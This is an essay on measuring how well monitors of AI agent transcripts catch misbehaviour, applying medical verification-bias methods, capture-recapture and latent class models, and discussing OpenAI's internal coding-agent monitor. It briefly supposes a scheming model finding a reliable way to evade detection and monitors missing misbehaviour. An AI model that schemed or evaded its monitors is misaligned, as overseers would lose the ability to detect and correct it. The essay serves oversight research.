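When detectors disagree about a transcript, at least one of them is wrong, and we can know this without labels. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this into a method by listing every set of scores that is compatible with the detectors' answers. Suppose a monitor flags four of ten transcripts and passes the other six. Zero to four of its flags could be correct, and zero to six of its passes, so there are 5 × 7 = 35 possible results, ranging from every answer being wrong to every answer being right.

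A second monitor that flags seven of the same ten disagrees with the first on at least three. In each disagreement one of them is wrong, so together they have made at least three mistakes, and at least one monitor has made two or more. This holds however strongly their errors are correlated.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, a companion paper by Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), uses the idea to build an alarm. Two graders, one of them GPT-4, compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and could prefer the first, prefer the second, or declare a tie. One grader gave these verdicts 5, 10 and 10 times, and the other gave them 4, 18 and 3 times. The method checks every way the 25 correct verdicts could be divided among the three kinds. In no case could both graders have been more than 50% accurate on every kind, so at least one grader must have missed that threshold, though the alarm cannot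 identify which. The alarm never goes off falsely, provided that the questions have correct answers.

When misbehaviour is rare, the method gives more information about total errors than about misses. Any two monitors in the opening example disagree on about 2,044 transcripts, so together they must have made at least that many errors, which is close to the true total of 2,268. But all 2,044 could be false alarms. If the only misbehaviour were in the 334 transcripts that both monitors flagged, each monitor would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of about 99%. An alarm set to go off when either rate fell below 90% would therefore not go off, even though each monitor actually misses 28% of all misbehaviour.

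## Audits that check only flagged cases

Many developers do have labels they can trust, because people read what the monitor flags. These labels cover only one side of the monitor's verdicts, however, and GovAI's account of how AI companies watch their internal agents describes just this arrangement. To see what it does to the measured error rates, suppose that reviewers correctly label every transcript they read. (Reviewers who make mistakes are a separate problem.)

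### What a review of the flags can measure

In the 100,000-transcript example, reviewers who read only the 1,395 flagged transcripts find 400 that contain misbehaviour and 995 that are harmless. Scoring the monitor on these transcripts alone gives a sensitivity of 400/400, or 100%, and a specificity of 0/995, or 0%, because the monitor flagged every transcript that the reviewers read. The true figures are 80% and 99%. Any monitor with at least one hit and one false alarm would get the same 100% and 0%, even if it flagged transcripts at random, so these figures carry no information about its accuracy.

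An audit that checks only flagged cases can still measure the monitor's positive predictive value, the share of flags that are true (400/1,395, or 28.7%), because the calculation doesn't use unflagged transcripts. Reviewers could also estimate it by reading a random fifth of the flags, but not by reading the most alarming fifth. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that predictive values are unbiased only if the decision to check a patient depends on the test result alone. If reviewers picked out 300 flags that looked serious and found misbehaviour in 200 of them, the resulting 67% would be the share of true flags in their selection, not among all the monitor's flags.

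Sensitivity is not identifiable from this audit. If m is the unknown number of misses, then

sensitivity = 400 / (400 + m),

and m could be anything from zero to 98,605. That allows any sensitivity from 0.4% to 100%, and another year of reading flags would not narrow the range. The false alarm rate is much easier to pin down. It equals 995 / (99,600 − m), which stays between 1.00% and 1.05% for any m up to 5,000. An evaluator who is confident that misbehaviour is rare can therefore learn the false alarm rate from flags alone.

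If the evaluator knew from another source that 500 of the transcripts contained misbehaviour, they could calculate the monitor's sensitivity, since 400 hits out of 500 cases is 80%. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) describes a Bayesian method for studies that check no negative results, which uses a prior to estimate prevalence. But the answer depends heavily on that prior. If the evaluator believed that between 450 and 1,000 of the transcripts contained misbehaviour, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

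### Adding a second monitor

If reviewers read everything that either of two monitors flags, they can compare the monitors' sensitivities even though they can't measure either one. Suppose the second monitor is the less accurate detector from the first example, with a sensitivity of 60%. Reviewers find 400 cases of misbehaviour among the first monitor's flags and 300 among the second's. Each sensitivity is the number of cases found divided by the same unknown total, so their ratio is 4 to 3.

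To go further, the evaluator has to estimate how many cases both monitors missed. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe estimators borrowed from capture-recapture, a technique for estimating the size of an animal population by catching, marking and recapturing animals. The simplest version assumes that the two monitors' errors are conditionally independent. Reviewers find 240 cases that both monitors flagged, 160 that only the first flagged and 60 that only the second flagged. Among the cases the second monitor caught, the first caught four times as many as it missed, so the same ratio should hold among the cases the second missed. That implies 160 / 4 = 40 cases missed by both, which is correct.

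This calculation fails when the monitors share a blind spot. In the earlier example where 100 of the 500 cases looked harmless to every monitor, two of those monitors would both miss 102 cases on average, but the calculation would give four. One estimator that Fanshawe and colleagues describe allows for dependence between monitors, provided it is equally strong among misbehaving and harmless transcripts. It would also give four here, because the monitors' false alarms are independent and only their misses are related.

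The same thing happens in a small medical dataset in the review. Doctors gave 1,309 patients a stool test for bowel cancer twice, and hospital records later showed that ten of them had cancer. Eight of the ten tested positive both times, one only the first time, and one neither time. If researchers had checked the records only of patients with a positive test, they would have found nine cancers, all in patients who tested positive the first time. The capture-recapture estimate of cancers missed by both tests would then have been zero, when the actual number was one, although a single patient is weak evidence.

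### The Begg-Greenes correction

Evaluators can estimate a monitor's sensitivity if reviewers also read some unflagged transcripts, but only if the estimate accounts for the small fraction they read. Suppose reviewers read every flagged transcript and a random 986 of the 98,605 unflagged ones, which is 1%. They should find about one case of misbehaviour that the monitor missed. If the evaluator pooled all the transcripts read without this adjustment, they would calculate a sensitivity of 400/401, or 99.8%, and a specificity of 985/1,980, or 50%.

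Auditing only flagged cases leads to verification bias, also called work-up bias, which has been common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that one review found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. Of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease, 31 had it.

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, derives it from Bayes' rule. For a monitor,

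sensitivity = P(flag) × P(misbehaviour given flag) / [P(flag) × P(misbehaviour given flag) + P(no flag) × P(misbehaviour given no flag)].

The evaluator can count the transcripts that the monitor flagged and passed without any labels. Reviewers then estimate the rate of misbehaviour in each group from the transcripts they read. Here, flagged transcripts with misbehaviour make up 0.01395 × 400/1,395 = 0.004 of all transcripts, and passed transcripts with misbehaviour make up 0.98605 × 1/986 = 0.001. The sensitivity is therefore 0.004 / 0.005, or 80%. The same calculation for harmless transcripts gives a specificity of 99%.

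Another way to reach the same answer is to weight each transcript by the inverse of its chance of being read.

| | Chance of being read | Each one counts as | Misbehaviour found | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 100% | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Unflagged | 1% | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The two methods give exactly the same estimate when a transcript's chance of being read depends only on the monitor's verdict. If reviewers read c of the n transcripts with the same verdict and find misbehaviour in d, the Begg and Greenes method multiplies n by d/c and weighting multiplies d by n/c, so both estimate nd/c cases of misbehaviour.

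The methods can differ when the chance also depends on other things, such as the length of the session. Begg and Greenes's approach then needs a model of how misbehaviour varies with length, and weighting needs the chance of being read at each length. Alonzo also describes a "doubly robust" estimator, which uses both and is correct in large samples if either is right. It estimates the number of misbehaving transcripts by adding up, over all transcripts,

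predicted chance of misbehaviour + (actual status − predicted chance) / chance of being read,

where the second term applies only to transcripts that reviewers read. Suppose another model's predictions for the unflagged transcripts add up to 60 cases, and those for the 986 that reviewers read add up to 0.6, but reviewers find one. The shortfall of 0.4 counts a hundredfold, so the estimate rises from 60 to 100. Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's verdicts in much the same way. If the auditor chose the transcripts by lottery, the chance of being read is known, and the estimate is sound however poor the predictions are.

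Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, tested this kind of audit on simulated health records. Hospitals use algorithms to find patients with a given condition, and doctors check the results by reading charts. In each of 162 scenarios with 3,000 patients, reviewers read the charts of every patient the algorithm had selected and a random 150 to 400 of the others. Without weighting, scoring the algorithm on those charts overstated its sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average and understated its specificity by 38. With weighting, the error in sensitivity fell to half a point, and the 95% intervals contained the true value about 96% of the time. Those intervals were still 23 points wide on average, even though 5% to 20% of the patients had the condition, at least ten times the prevalence in the monitor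 example.

### When reviewers follow hunches

The Begg-Greenes correction assumes that labels are missing at random. This means that among transcripts with the same monitor verdict, and the same values of any other recorded variables the evaluator adjusts for, the decision to check a transcript must not depend on whether it contains misbehaviour. Choosing transcripts at random within these groups guarantees this. Reviewers who choose for themselves usually violate the assumption, because they tend to pick transcripts that look odd in ways nobody has recorded.

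Suppose reviewers pick 986 unflagged transcripts by instinct, and are five times as likely to pick a misbehaving transcript as a harmless one. They will find about five misses, where a random sample would contain about one. The correction scales up those five as if the sample were random and gives an estimate of 500 misses, so the monitor's sensitivity appears to be 44% when it is actually 80%. Reviewers with better instincts would make the estimated sensitivity even lower. If reviewers instead favoured short, routine sessions where agents rarely misbehave, the estimate would be too high.

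Even a weak preference for checking patients who have the condition can make sensitivity estimates less accurate. When Tang and colleagues repeated their 162 scenarios with part of the sample chosen so that these patients had 1.2 times the odds of being checked, the sensitivity estimates fell and the intervals contained the true value less often.

Doctors' hunches may have had a much larger effect in a study that Alonzo uses as an example. Of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, 80 had a positive stress echocardiogram (an ultrasound of the heart under exertion). Doctors then examined the arteries directly in 50 of those 80, but in only 28 of the 407 who tested negative.

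| | Disease | No disease | Not checked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 43 | 7 | 30 |
| Negative | 15 | 13 | 379 |

Using only the checked patients, the test's sensitivity is 74% and its specificity is 65%. The Begg-Greenes correction changes these to 24% and 94%. The sensitivity of 74% is clearly wrong, but the corrected one could easily be wrong too, because it assumes that the 28 checked patients with negative results were typical of all 407. Of those 28, 15 had coronary artery disease, and doctors probably ordered an invasive procedure after a negative result because something else about the patient worried them. If patients with the disease were five times as likely to be checked after a negative result as those without it, the corrected sensitivity would be 47%.

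Reviewers can use their instincts to choose which unflagged transcripts to read, as long as they don't extrapolate from those transcripts to others and then draw a random sample from the rest. If they found ten misses by instinct and one more in a random 1% of the remaining transcripts, the estimate would be 10 + 100 = 110 misses. This method doesn't assume anything about how good the reviewers' instincts are.

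### Bounds when checking was not random

If reviewers did not choose unflagged transcripts at random, an evaluator can still calculate how the estimate changes with the strength of their preference for transcripts containing misbehaviour. Suppose reviewers were k times as likely to pick an unflagged transcript if it contained misbehaviour. The odds of misbehaviour among the unflagged transcripts they read are then k times too high, so the evaluator divides those odds by k. Zhou published a version of this correction in 1993. For the audit that found five misses in 986 transcripts, the correction gives the following results.

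| k | Estimated misses | Monitor's sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 500 | 44% |
| 2 | 251 | 61% |
| 5 | 100 | 80% |
| 10 | 50 | 89% |

An evaluator cannot tell from the audit which row is right. Alonzo notes that k is usually unknown and may be hard to estimate, so the evaluator would have to justify a range of values, perhaps by having reviewers also read a small random sample.

*A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (Kosinski and Barnhart, 2003) plots the pairs of sensitivity and specificity that result from every possible combination of disease statuses for the unchecked patients, so it doesn't require a choice of k. Alonzo calls this set of pairs the test ignorance region. In the chest pain study, sensitivity is lowest if none of the 30 unchecked positives had the disease and all 379 unchecked negatives did, which gives 43/437, or 10%. The opposite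 case gives the highest sensitivity, 73/88, or 83%.

That range is wide, but the region excludes the uncorrected pair of 74% sensitivity and 65% specificity, whatever we assume about the unchecked patients. For the specificity to be as low as 65%, at least 323 of the unchecked negatives would need to have had the disease, and the sensitivity could then be no higher than about 16%. For an audit that checks only flagged cases, the bounds on sensitivity are the 0.4% to 100% given earlier.

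A more ambitious approach estimates the reviewers' preference from the data. Arifin and Yusof illustrate this with 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Doctors checked only 471 of them by angiography (an X-ray of the arteries), including 30% of those with a positive scan and 3% of those with a negative one.

| Method | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Checked patients only | 97.5% (95–100%) | 14.4% |
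| Begg-Greenes | 81.9% (68–93%) | 59.2% |
| Begg-Greenes, allowing for age | 84.0% (70–94%) | 59.1% |
| Checking may depend on disease | 71.2% (62–80%) | 64.4% |
| Checking may depend on disease, allowing for age | 71.3% (51–89%) | 64.6% |

The data do not determine the 71.2% figure, although it may look the safest. Its model does not assume that checking was missing at random, and its interval is narrower than the Begg-Greenes estimate's. But the model has six unknowns: prevalence, sensitivity, specificity and three numbers that describe how doctors chose patients. The data consist of six counts with a known total, so they supply only five free numbers. Many combinations of values fit perfectly, and the software returned one of them.

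The published estimates are also hard to believe, because they imply that, among patients with a positive scan, doctors checked 21% of those who had the disease and 47% of those who did not. If having the disease had tripled a patient's odds of being checked, the same counts would give a sensitivity of 88%. Adding age supplies more numbers but widens the interval to between 51% and 89%. Evaluators of monitors should be suspicious of any software said to correct for reviewers' hunches without extra data, even if it reports a narrow interval.

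### The cost of finding rare misses

Random selection removes the bias but leaves a lot of random error when misses are rare. The next table shows how the result of checking the 986 unflagged transcripts could vary by chance.

| Misses found | Chance of this result | Estimated sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 37% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 80% |
| 2 | 18% | 67% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 57% or less |

Even reviewers whose estimate happens to be right can't be confident in it. If they find one miss in a sample of 986 unflagged transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for misses among all the unflagged transcripts runs from about three to 557. The monitor's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 99%.

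Even if reviewers find no misses in a random 1% sample, the monitor may have missed many cases. If there were K misses, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be about 0.99 to the power K. This falls to 5% when K is about 298, so with 400 cases caught, the audit shows with 95% confidence only that sensitivity is at least 400/698, or 57%. The usual formula would give an estimate of 100% with a standard error of zero. When reviewers find no misses, Tang and colleagues replace it with a similar exact bound, which is slightly more conservative and would give 52% here.

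When reviewers read all the flags and a small share of the rest, a simple rule describes the precision:

standard error of sensitivity ≈ sensitivity × miss rate / √(misses found).

With one miss, the standard error of the sensitivity estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 / 1, or 16 percentage points. The number of flags and the number of harmless transcripts read barely affect it. To estimate the sensitivity to within ten points with 95% confidence, reviewers would need to read about 8,800 unflagged transcripts. To get within five points, they would need to read about 28,000.

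*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows that corrected estimates can depend heavily on a single case. In its hypothetical screening study of 500 people, doctors check 40 of the 400 people with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 100% if none of the 40 have cancer, 87% if one does and 77% if two do. Cronin and Vickers argue that no robust method should change its answer this much because of one patient.

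They found the same weakness in published work. A study of self-collected swabs for detecting cervical disease reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% from 435 women, but doctors had found no false negatives among the women they checked. One false negative would have reduced the estimate to 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans in 14,273 patients had found 32 false negatives and reported a sensitivity of 65%. With 25 false negatives, the estimate would have been 68%, and with 40 it would have been 62%.

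Cronin and Vickers also ran simulations to find out whether the total number of checks matters. The simulated test had a 75% chance of scoring a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. In studies of 5,000 people where doctors checked 10%, mostly those with high scores, the corrected estimates of this chance ranged from 58% to 86%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. When doctors checked 60% of people but almost nobody with a low score, the intervals contained it only 67% of the time. When they checked 10% but spread the checks more evenly, this rose to 93%. A developer that reviews thousands of alerts may therefore know less about its monitor's misses than one that reviews a few hundred alerts and uses the rest of its reviewers' time to check unflagged transcripts.

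### Sampling by suspicion score

Most monitors give each transcript a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. If misses tend to fall just below the threshold, reviewers can find more of them by reading a larger share of the high-scoring unflagged transcripts. The estimate of misses stays unbiased as long as every unflagged transcript has a known, nonzero chance of being read and the evaluator weights each transcript read by the inverse of that chance.

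Suppose the top 5% of unflagged transcripts by score, about 4,930, contain 80 of the 100 misses, and the other 93,675 contain 20. Neyman allocation, a standard rule in survey sampling, makes the number of checks in each band proportional to

size of band × √[p(1 − p)],

where p is the share of transcripts in the band that are misses. The rule assigns 310 of the 986 checks to the high-scoring band and 676 to the low-scoring one. A miss in the first then counts as 16 and a miss in the second as 139. The standard error of the monitor's sensitivity falls from 16 percentage points to 10, which would otherwise have taken about 2,450 checks.

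The rule puts two thirds of the checks in the lower-scoring band, which has only a fifth of the misses, because that band is so large that even a low rate of misses there creates much of the uncertainty. If reviewers read only the high-scoring band, they would estimate 80 misses and a sensitivity of 83%, and could not learn about the other 20 misses.

The gain depends on how well the scores predict misses. If all 100 misses were in the low-scoring band, the same allocation would give a standard error of 19 points, which is worse than the 16 from a simple random sample. Reviewers would also have a 49% chance of finding no misses, compared with 37% for the simple random sample. The misses could easily all score low, because a monitor that does not recognise some kind of misbehaviour will probably give it a low score. Sorting the transcripts by the scores of a different type of detector would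 reduce this risk.

Even when the allocation works well on average, it raises the upper limit that reviewers can place on the number of misses. If the low-scoring band contained 20 misses, the 676 checks there would find none 87% of the time. If they found none, there could still be up to about 413 misses in the band, which would reduce the sensitivity to 45% even if the estimate of 80 misses in the other band were right. A simple random sample would have put 937 checks in the low-scoring band, and finding no misses there would have lowered the limit to about 298. An evaluator who mainly worries about misbehaviour that the monitor cannot detect at all should therefore sample more evenly than the rule suggests.

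In practice, the evaluator does not know where the misses are, so Tang and colleagues first had reviewers read a small random pilot sample. If they estimated from the pilot that score-guided sampling would reduce the variance by more than about 9%, they allocated the remaining checks by Neyman's rule. Otherwise, they kept sampling at random. The method did little harm when the scores were uninformative, but it reduced typical errors and interval widths by only about 4% when misses were strongly concentrated among high scores.

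The researchers then tested the audit on real records of breast cancer patients, using an algorithm that detects whether the cancer has returned. Reviewers had already read every chart, so the researchers knew the right answers and could simulate the audit 500 times. The algorithm's true sensitivity for recurrence within three years was 63%. When the audit checked all of the algorithm's positives and 125 of its negatives, the estimates ranged from 45% to 87%, whichever way the negatives were chosen. Score-guided sampling did slightly better for recurrence within four years, but not within three or five.

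One reason is that a pilot of 75 charts finds very few misses, so it gives little guidance about where the others are. The scores were also only mildly informative, so even with perfect knowledge of where the misses were, the best allocation would have reduced the variance by only 7% to 19%. The gain is much larger in the invented monitor example because 80% of the misses are in 5% of the transcripts. A developer would need evidence before assuming a similar concentration.

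### OpenAI's alert counts

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from a monitor of the coding agents that its staff use. IT Brief UK reported that the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and the company's safety and security teams reviewed them. Many of these conversations came from employees deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

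These figures are good evidence that the monitor raises few false alarms at the moderate level. If there were 20 million trajectories, it flagged one in 20,000, so its specificity was above 99.99% even if every alert was false, unless most of the trajectories contained misbehaviour. A thousand alerts in five months is also only about seven a day, which a small team can read carefully.

OpenAI could calculate the share of alerts that were genuine from its reviews, after setting aside the deliberate tests. But neither that share nor the number of alerts determines how much misbehaviour the monitor missed. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 of the alerts were real incidents from ordinary work. If one in 100,000 of the unflagged trajectories contained something equally serious, there would be 200 misses and the monitor's sensitivity would be 67%. If one in 10,000 did, there would be 2,000 misses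 and the sensitivity would be 17%. Both rates are too low for anyone to tell them apart by browsing. The alerts from deliberate tests could provide evidence about sensitivity, but only alongside a count of the tests that raised no alert. OpenAI also used a different kind of evidence by comparing the monitor's alerts with incidents that employees had reported.

Zero alerts at the highest severity level are harder to interpret, because the number of severe cases they rule out depends on the monitor's sensitivity, which nobody has measured. If the monitor misses each severe case with probability q, independently of the others, it misses all n cases with probability qⁿ. A monitor that caught 80% of severe cases would miss two in a row only 4% of the time, so zero alerts would be fairly strong evidence that there had been at most one. If it caught only 10%, it could miss as many as 28 with a probability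 above 5%. If a scheming model had found one reliable way to avoid detection, the misses would not be independent, and zero alerts would provide almost no evidence of how often the model had used it.

A random audit of unflagged trajectories could supply some of the missing information, but ruling out rare misbehaviour would take a very large sample. If reviewers read n random trajectories and find no misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. They would have to read 300,000 to show that fewer than one in 100,000 contained a moderate incident, and even then the monitor's sensitivity in the illustration could be as low as 67%. Reading 3,000 is more realistic. If all of them were harmless, OpenAI could say with some confidence that its agents misbehaved unnoticed in fewer than one trajectory in 1,000, which could still mean almost 20,000 trajectories out of 20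 million.

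## Audits by fallible reviewers

In real audits, reviewers usually leave most unflagged transcripts unread and mislabel some of those they read. Suppose they read all 1,395 flagged transcripts and a random 986 of the 98,605 unflagged ones. Like the reviewer in the earlier examples, they catch 90% of the misbehaviour in the transcripts they read and wrongly mark 0.5% of the harmless ones as misbehaviour. Given a transcript's true label, their errors are independent of the monitor's.

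The reviewers mark about 365 of the flagged transcripts as misbehaviour, and 360 of those really are. The unflagged sample contains about one real miss, which they will probably find, and 985 harmless transcripts, of which they wrongly mark about five. Because the reviewers read only 1% of the unflagged transcripts, the Begg-Greenes correction multiplies the number of marks in this sample by 100. This gives about 583 apparent misses, so the monitor's sensitivity appears to be 365 / (365 + 583), or 38.5%, when it is actually 80%.

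The same reviewers would have produced the same 38.5% if they had read all 100,000 transcripts. The correction removes the bias from unread transcripts but not the bias from wrong labels. It also gives the reviewers' mistakes very unequal weight. Five false positives among the flagged transcripts add five cases to the estimate, while five in the unflagged sample add 500.

### Modelling both kinds of error together

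A joint model treats every transcript's true status as unobserved and most of the reviewers' verdicts as missing. Let p be the prevalence of misbehaviour, S and F the monitor's sensitivity and false alarm rate, and s and f the reviewers' sensitivity and false alarm rate. Each transcript has one of five outcomes.

| Monitor | Reviewers | Expected number | Probability |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Flags | Mark | 365 | pSs + (1 − p)Ff |
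| Flags | Clear | 1,030 | pS(1 − s) + (1 − p)F(1 − f) |
| Passes | Mark | 5.8 | 0.01 × [p(1 − S)s + (1 − p)(1 − F)f] |
| Passes | Clear | 980.2 | 0.01 × [p(1 − S)(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − F)(1 − f)] |
| Passes | Do not read | 97,619 | 0.99 × [p(1 − S) + (1 − p)(1 − F)] |

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all 100,000 transcripts, and the evaluator finds the values that maximise it. The factors 0.01 and 0.99 are the chances that reviewers read or skip an unflagged transcript. They depend only on the monitor's verdict, so they don't affect the estimates. If reviewers chose transcripts by instinct, these chances would also depend on the true status and add unknowns.

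The audit provides three numbers: the monitor's flag rate, the share of flagged transcripts that reviewers mark as misbehaviour, and the share of unflagged transcripts that they mark. Because there are five unknowns, the evaluator needs two more values from elsewhere, most naturally the reviewers' error rates. The evaluator can then apply Staquet's correction to each group of transcripts.

For the flags, this gives (365 − 7) / 0.895 = 400. For the unflagged sample, it gives (5.825 − 4.93) / 0.895 = 1, which represents 100 misses, so the estimated sensitivity is the correct 80%. The reviewers' J of 0.895 cancels as before, so estimating the monitor's sensitivity requires only the reviewers' false alarm rate. Estimating its specificity requires only their miss rate, and estimating prevalence requires both rates.

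The joint correction is right on average, but an evaluator can learn very little from a single audit of this size. The next table shows how the result changes when the number of marks in the unflagged sample varies by chance.

| Unflagged transcripts marked | Chance | Begg-Greenes alone | Joint correction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 or fewer | 31% | 48% or more | Above 100% |
| 5 | 17% | 42% | 98% |
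| 6 | 16% | 38% | 77% |
| 7 | 13% | 34% | 63% |
| 8 or more | 23% | 31% or less | 54% or less |

The standard error of the corrected sensitivity is about 43 percentage points for these fallible reviewers, compared with 16 for reviewers who never err. To estimate the sensitivity to within ten points with 95% confidence, the fallible reviewers would have to read about 64,000 of the unflagged transcripts instead of 8,800, even if the evaluator knew their error rates exactly.

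The joint model also assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent of the monitor's, given the true label. If the reviewers catch everything that the monitor catches but only half of what it misses, and their overall sensitivity is 90%, the corrected estimate of the monitor's sensitivity is 89%, although the true value is 80%. Mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts, so that reviewers don't know the monitor's verdicts, removes one source of dependence.

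### Investigating a few cases thoroughly

Investigating a small number of cases thoroughly can supply the missing information, as Albert and Dodd proposed in 2008 in a follow-up to their warning about latent class models. Their method fits one model to all the cases, including those that nobody has checked. When investigators establish that a transcript contains misbehaviour, the model drops the term for harmless transcripts from that transcript's likelihood, so the transcript gives direct evidence about the error rates.

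*Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Albert and Dodd had simulated six tests with the same sensitivity and specificity, whereas Koukounari and colleagues let the tests differ and varied the prevalence. They compared a model with independent errors, a random-effects model, and one in which every test is always right about some patients. The models fitted poorly when infection was rare, and Koukounari and colleagues concluded that some confirmed cases are necessary in such settings. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to evaluate a monitor without any thorough investigations, since misbehaviour is probably rarer than most infections studied this way.

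For a monitor, the choice of cases to investigate matters more than their number. Suppose specialists investigate the six or so unflagged transcripts that the reviewers marked, for example by examining the affected files and asking users what they had authorised. They would dismiss about five and confirm the real miss, if the reviewers had found it. On average that leaves 0.9 confirmed misses, which represent 90 misses overall. With 360 real cases among the flags, the estimated sensitivity is 360 / 450, or 80%. The reviewers' own miss rate doesn't bias the estimate because they overlook a tenth of both the monitor's hits and its misses. These investigations reduce the standard error from 43 points to about 17.

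Investigating only the flags would be a much worse use of the specialists' time, although flags look more urgent. If specialists settled all 1,395 flags and ordinary reviewers labelled the unflagged sample, the estimate would be 400 / (400 + 582.5), or 41%. The review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues covers methods for such designs, called differential verification, in which some cases get the best reference test and others get a weaker one.

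However, checking only the transcripts that reviewers marked is a form of discrepant analysis. To find misbehaviour that both the monitor and the reviewers missed, specialists would also have to investigate a random sample of the transcripts the reviewers cleared.

### A tuberculosis survey with untested people

Keter and colleagues dealt with both problems in a 2024 analysis of a survey of 9,869 people aged 15 or over in a rural district of KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. Everyone answered questions about symptoms and had a chest X-ray, which was read by both a radiologist and a program called CAD4TB. People were eligible for sputum tests if they reported a symptom, had an abnormal X-ray or had a CAD4TB score above a threshold.

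| Group | People | Symptom questions and X-ray | Sputum tests |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Eligible and tested | 4,942 | Yes | Yes |
| Eligible but not tested | 1,427 | Yes | No |
| Not eligible | 3,500 | Yes | No |

The two sputum tests were a DNA test called Xpert Ultra, which was positive in 41 people, and a laboratory culture, which was positive in 51. Both tests miss many infections, so the people who were tested had unreliable labels and the rest had none.

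The researchers fitted a Bayesian latent class model with a separate prevalence for each of the three groups. The model allowed for shared mistakes between the radiologist and the program, which read the same images, and between the two tests of the same sputum. It also allowed for symptoms and X-ray findings both wrongly suggesting tuberculosis, for instance in people with pneumonia. The researchers estimated missing sputum results along with the model's other unknowns.

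One version of the model assumed that the sputum tests were equally accurate in all three groups. The researchers preferred a version that allowed the tests to be positive less often in the untested groups and assumed that tuberculosis was no more common in those groups than among the people tested. This version also used earlier evidence that tuberculosis was uncommon and that the sputum tests rarely gave false positives. The next table compares the preferred version's results with two analyses of the tested people alone. In the first column, anyone with a positive sputum test counts as infected.

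| | Tested people, sputum tests as truth | Tested people, latent class model | Everyone, preferred model (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prevalence | 1.4% | 1.3% | 0.7% (0.5–1.1%) |
| Any symptom, sensitivity | 17.7% | 19.1% | 23.0% (13–35%) |
| Any symptom, specificity | 83.0% | 83.0% | 89.5% (89–90%) |
| Radiologist, sensitivity | 82.5% | 92.1% | 83.6% (71–93%) |
| Radiologist, specificity | 67.1% | 67.3% | 80.6% (80–81%) |
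| CAD4TB, sensitivity | 90.1% | 96.7% | 89.0% (79–97%) |
| CAD4TB, specificity | 54.6% | 54.7% | 64.8% (64–66%) |
| Xpert Ultra, sensitivity | – | 59.3% | 61.6% (41–77%) |
| Culture, sensitivity | – | 64.1% | 65.9% (45–81%) |

Including the untested people halved the estimated prevalence and raised the specificity of all three screening methods. The radiologist's sensitivity hardly differs between the first and last columns because two large adjustments nearly cancelled. Allowing for errors in the sputum tests raised it by ten points, and including the untested people lowered it by almost nine. Correcting for only one of these problems would have left the sensitivity further from the final estimate than correcting for neither.

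The version that assumed equal accuracy gave a prevalence of 0.9% and a similar sensitivity for the radiologist, but with a much wider interval, from 54% to 95%. Adjusting for age, sex and HIV status changed the preferred model's estimates only slightly.

None of the 3,500 people whom the screening had cleared, the ineligible group, had a sputum test, so the model had no direct evidence about them. It estimated their prevalence at 0.1%, with an interval from 0.0% to 0.4%. Keter and colleagues conclude that the survey design could have missed up to 15.3% of all cases, but that figure seems to be the ratio of the ineligible group's prevalence to the overall prevalence. The group made up only 35% of the sample, so its share of the cases would be about 5%. The researchers recommend that future surveys give sputum tests to a random sample of ineligible people, which is equivalent to reading a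 random sample of unflagged transcripts.

The researchers also tested the model on 100 simulated populations of 10,000 people, where they knew who was infected. The true prevalence was 2.0%. Treating the sputum tests as perfect and ignoring untested people gave an estimate of 4.1%, while the preferred model gave 1.7% (95% interval 1.2% to 2.4%). This is a clear improvement, although the researchers had specified in the model which tests shared mistakes. In the eligible but untested group, the true prevalence was 2.7%, just above the model's interval of 0.5% to 2.6%.

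A much cruder method got the overall prevalence exactly right in the simulation. It counted everyone with a positive sputum test as sick and everyone without a test as healthy. The false positives happened to offset the cases it missed, but they would not at higher prevalences. A developer who counts unread transcripts as harmless could also get the right answer by luck, but would have no way of knowing that the errors had cancelled out.

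### Filters, models and people in sequence

Many monitoring systems work in stages, and each stage judges only what the previous one flagged. Fanshawe and colleagues call this conditional testing. For a fast filter, a slower model and a human reviewer, the chance that misbehaviour ends up as a confirmed incident is

chance that the filter flags it × chance that the model flags it, given that the filter did × chance that the reviewer confirms it, given that both did.

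Multiplying the three detectors' separate sensitivities would be correct only if their errors were conditionally independent. The review shows how this assumption can mislead, using a stool test for bowel cancer that had a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity of 90.1% when used once. If errors were independent, repeating the test and counting a patient as positive when either result was positive would give a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 81.1%. In the data, which included only ten cancers, the figures were 90.0% and 86.4%, because the two tests tended to err on the same patients.

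Fanshawe and colleagues then allowed for hospital records that might have missed some cancers. They assumed that the records contained no false positives and that both stool tests were equally accurate. The estimated sensitivity of a single test fell from 90% to 82%, with an interval from 57% to 96%. They note that this result depends on their prior for the accuracy of the records.

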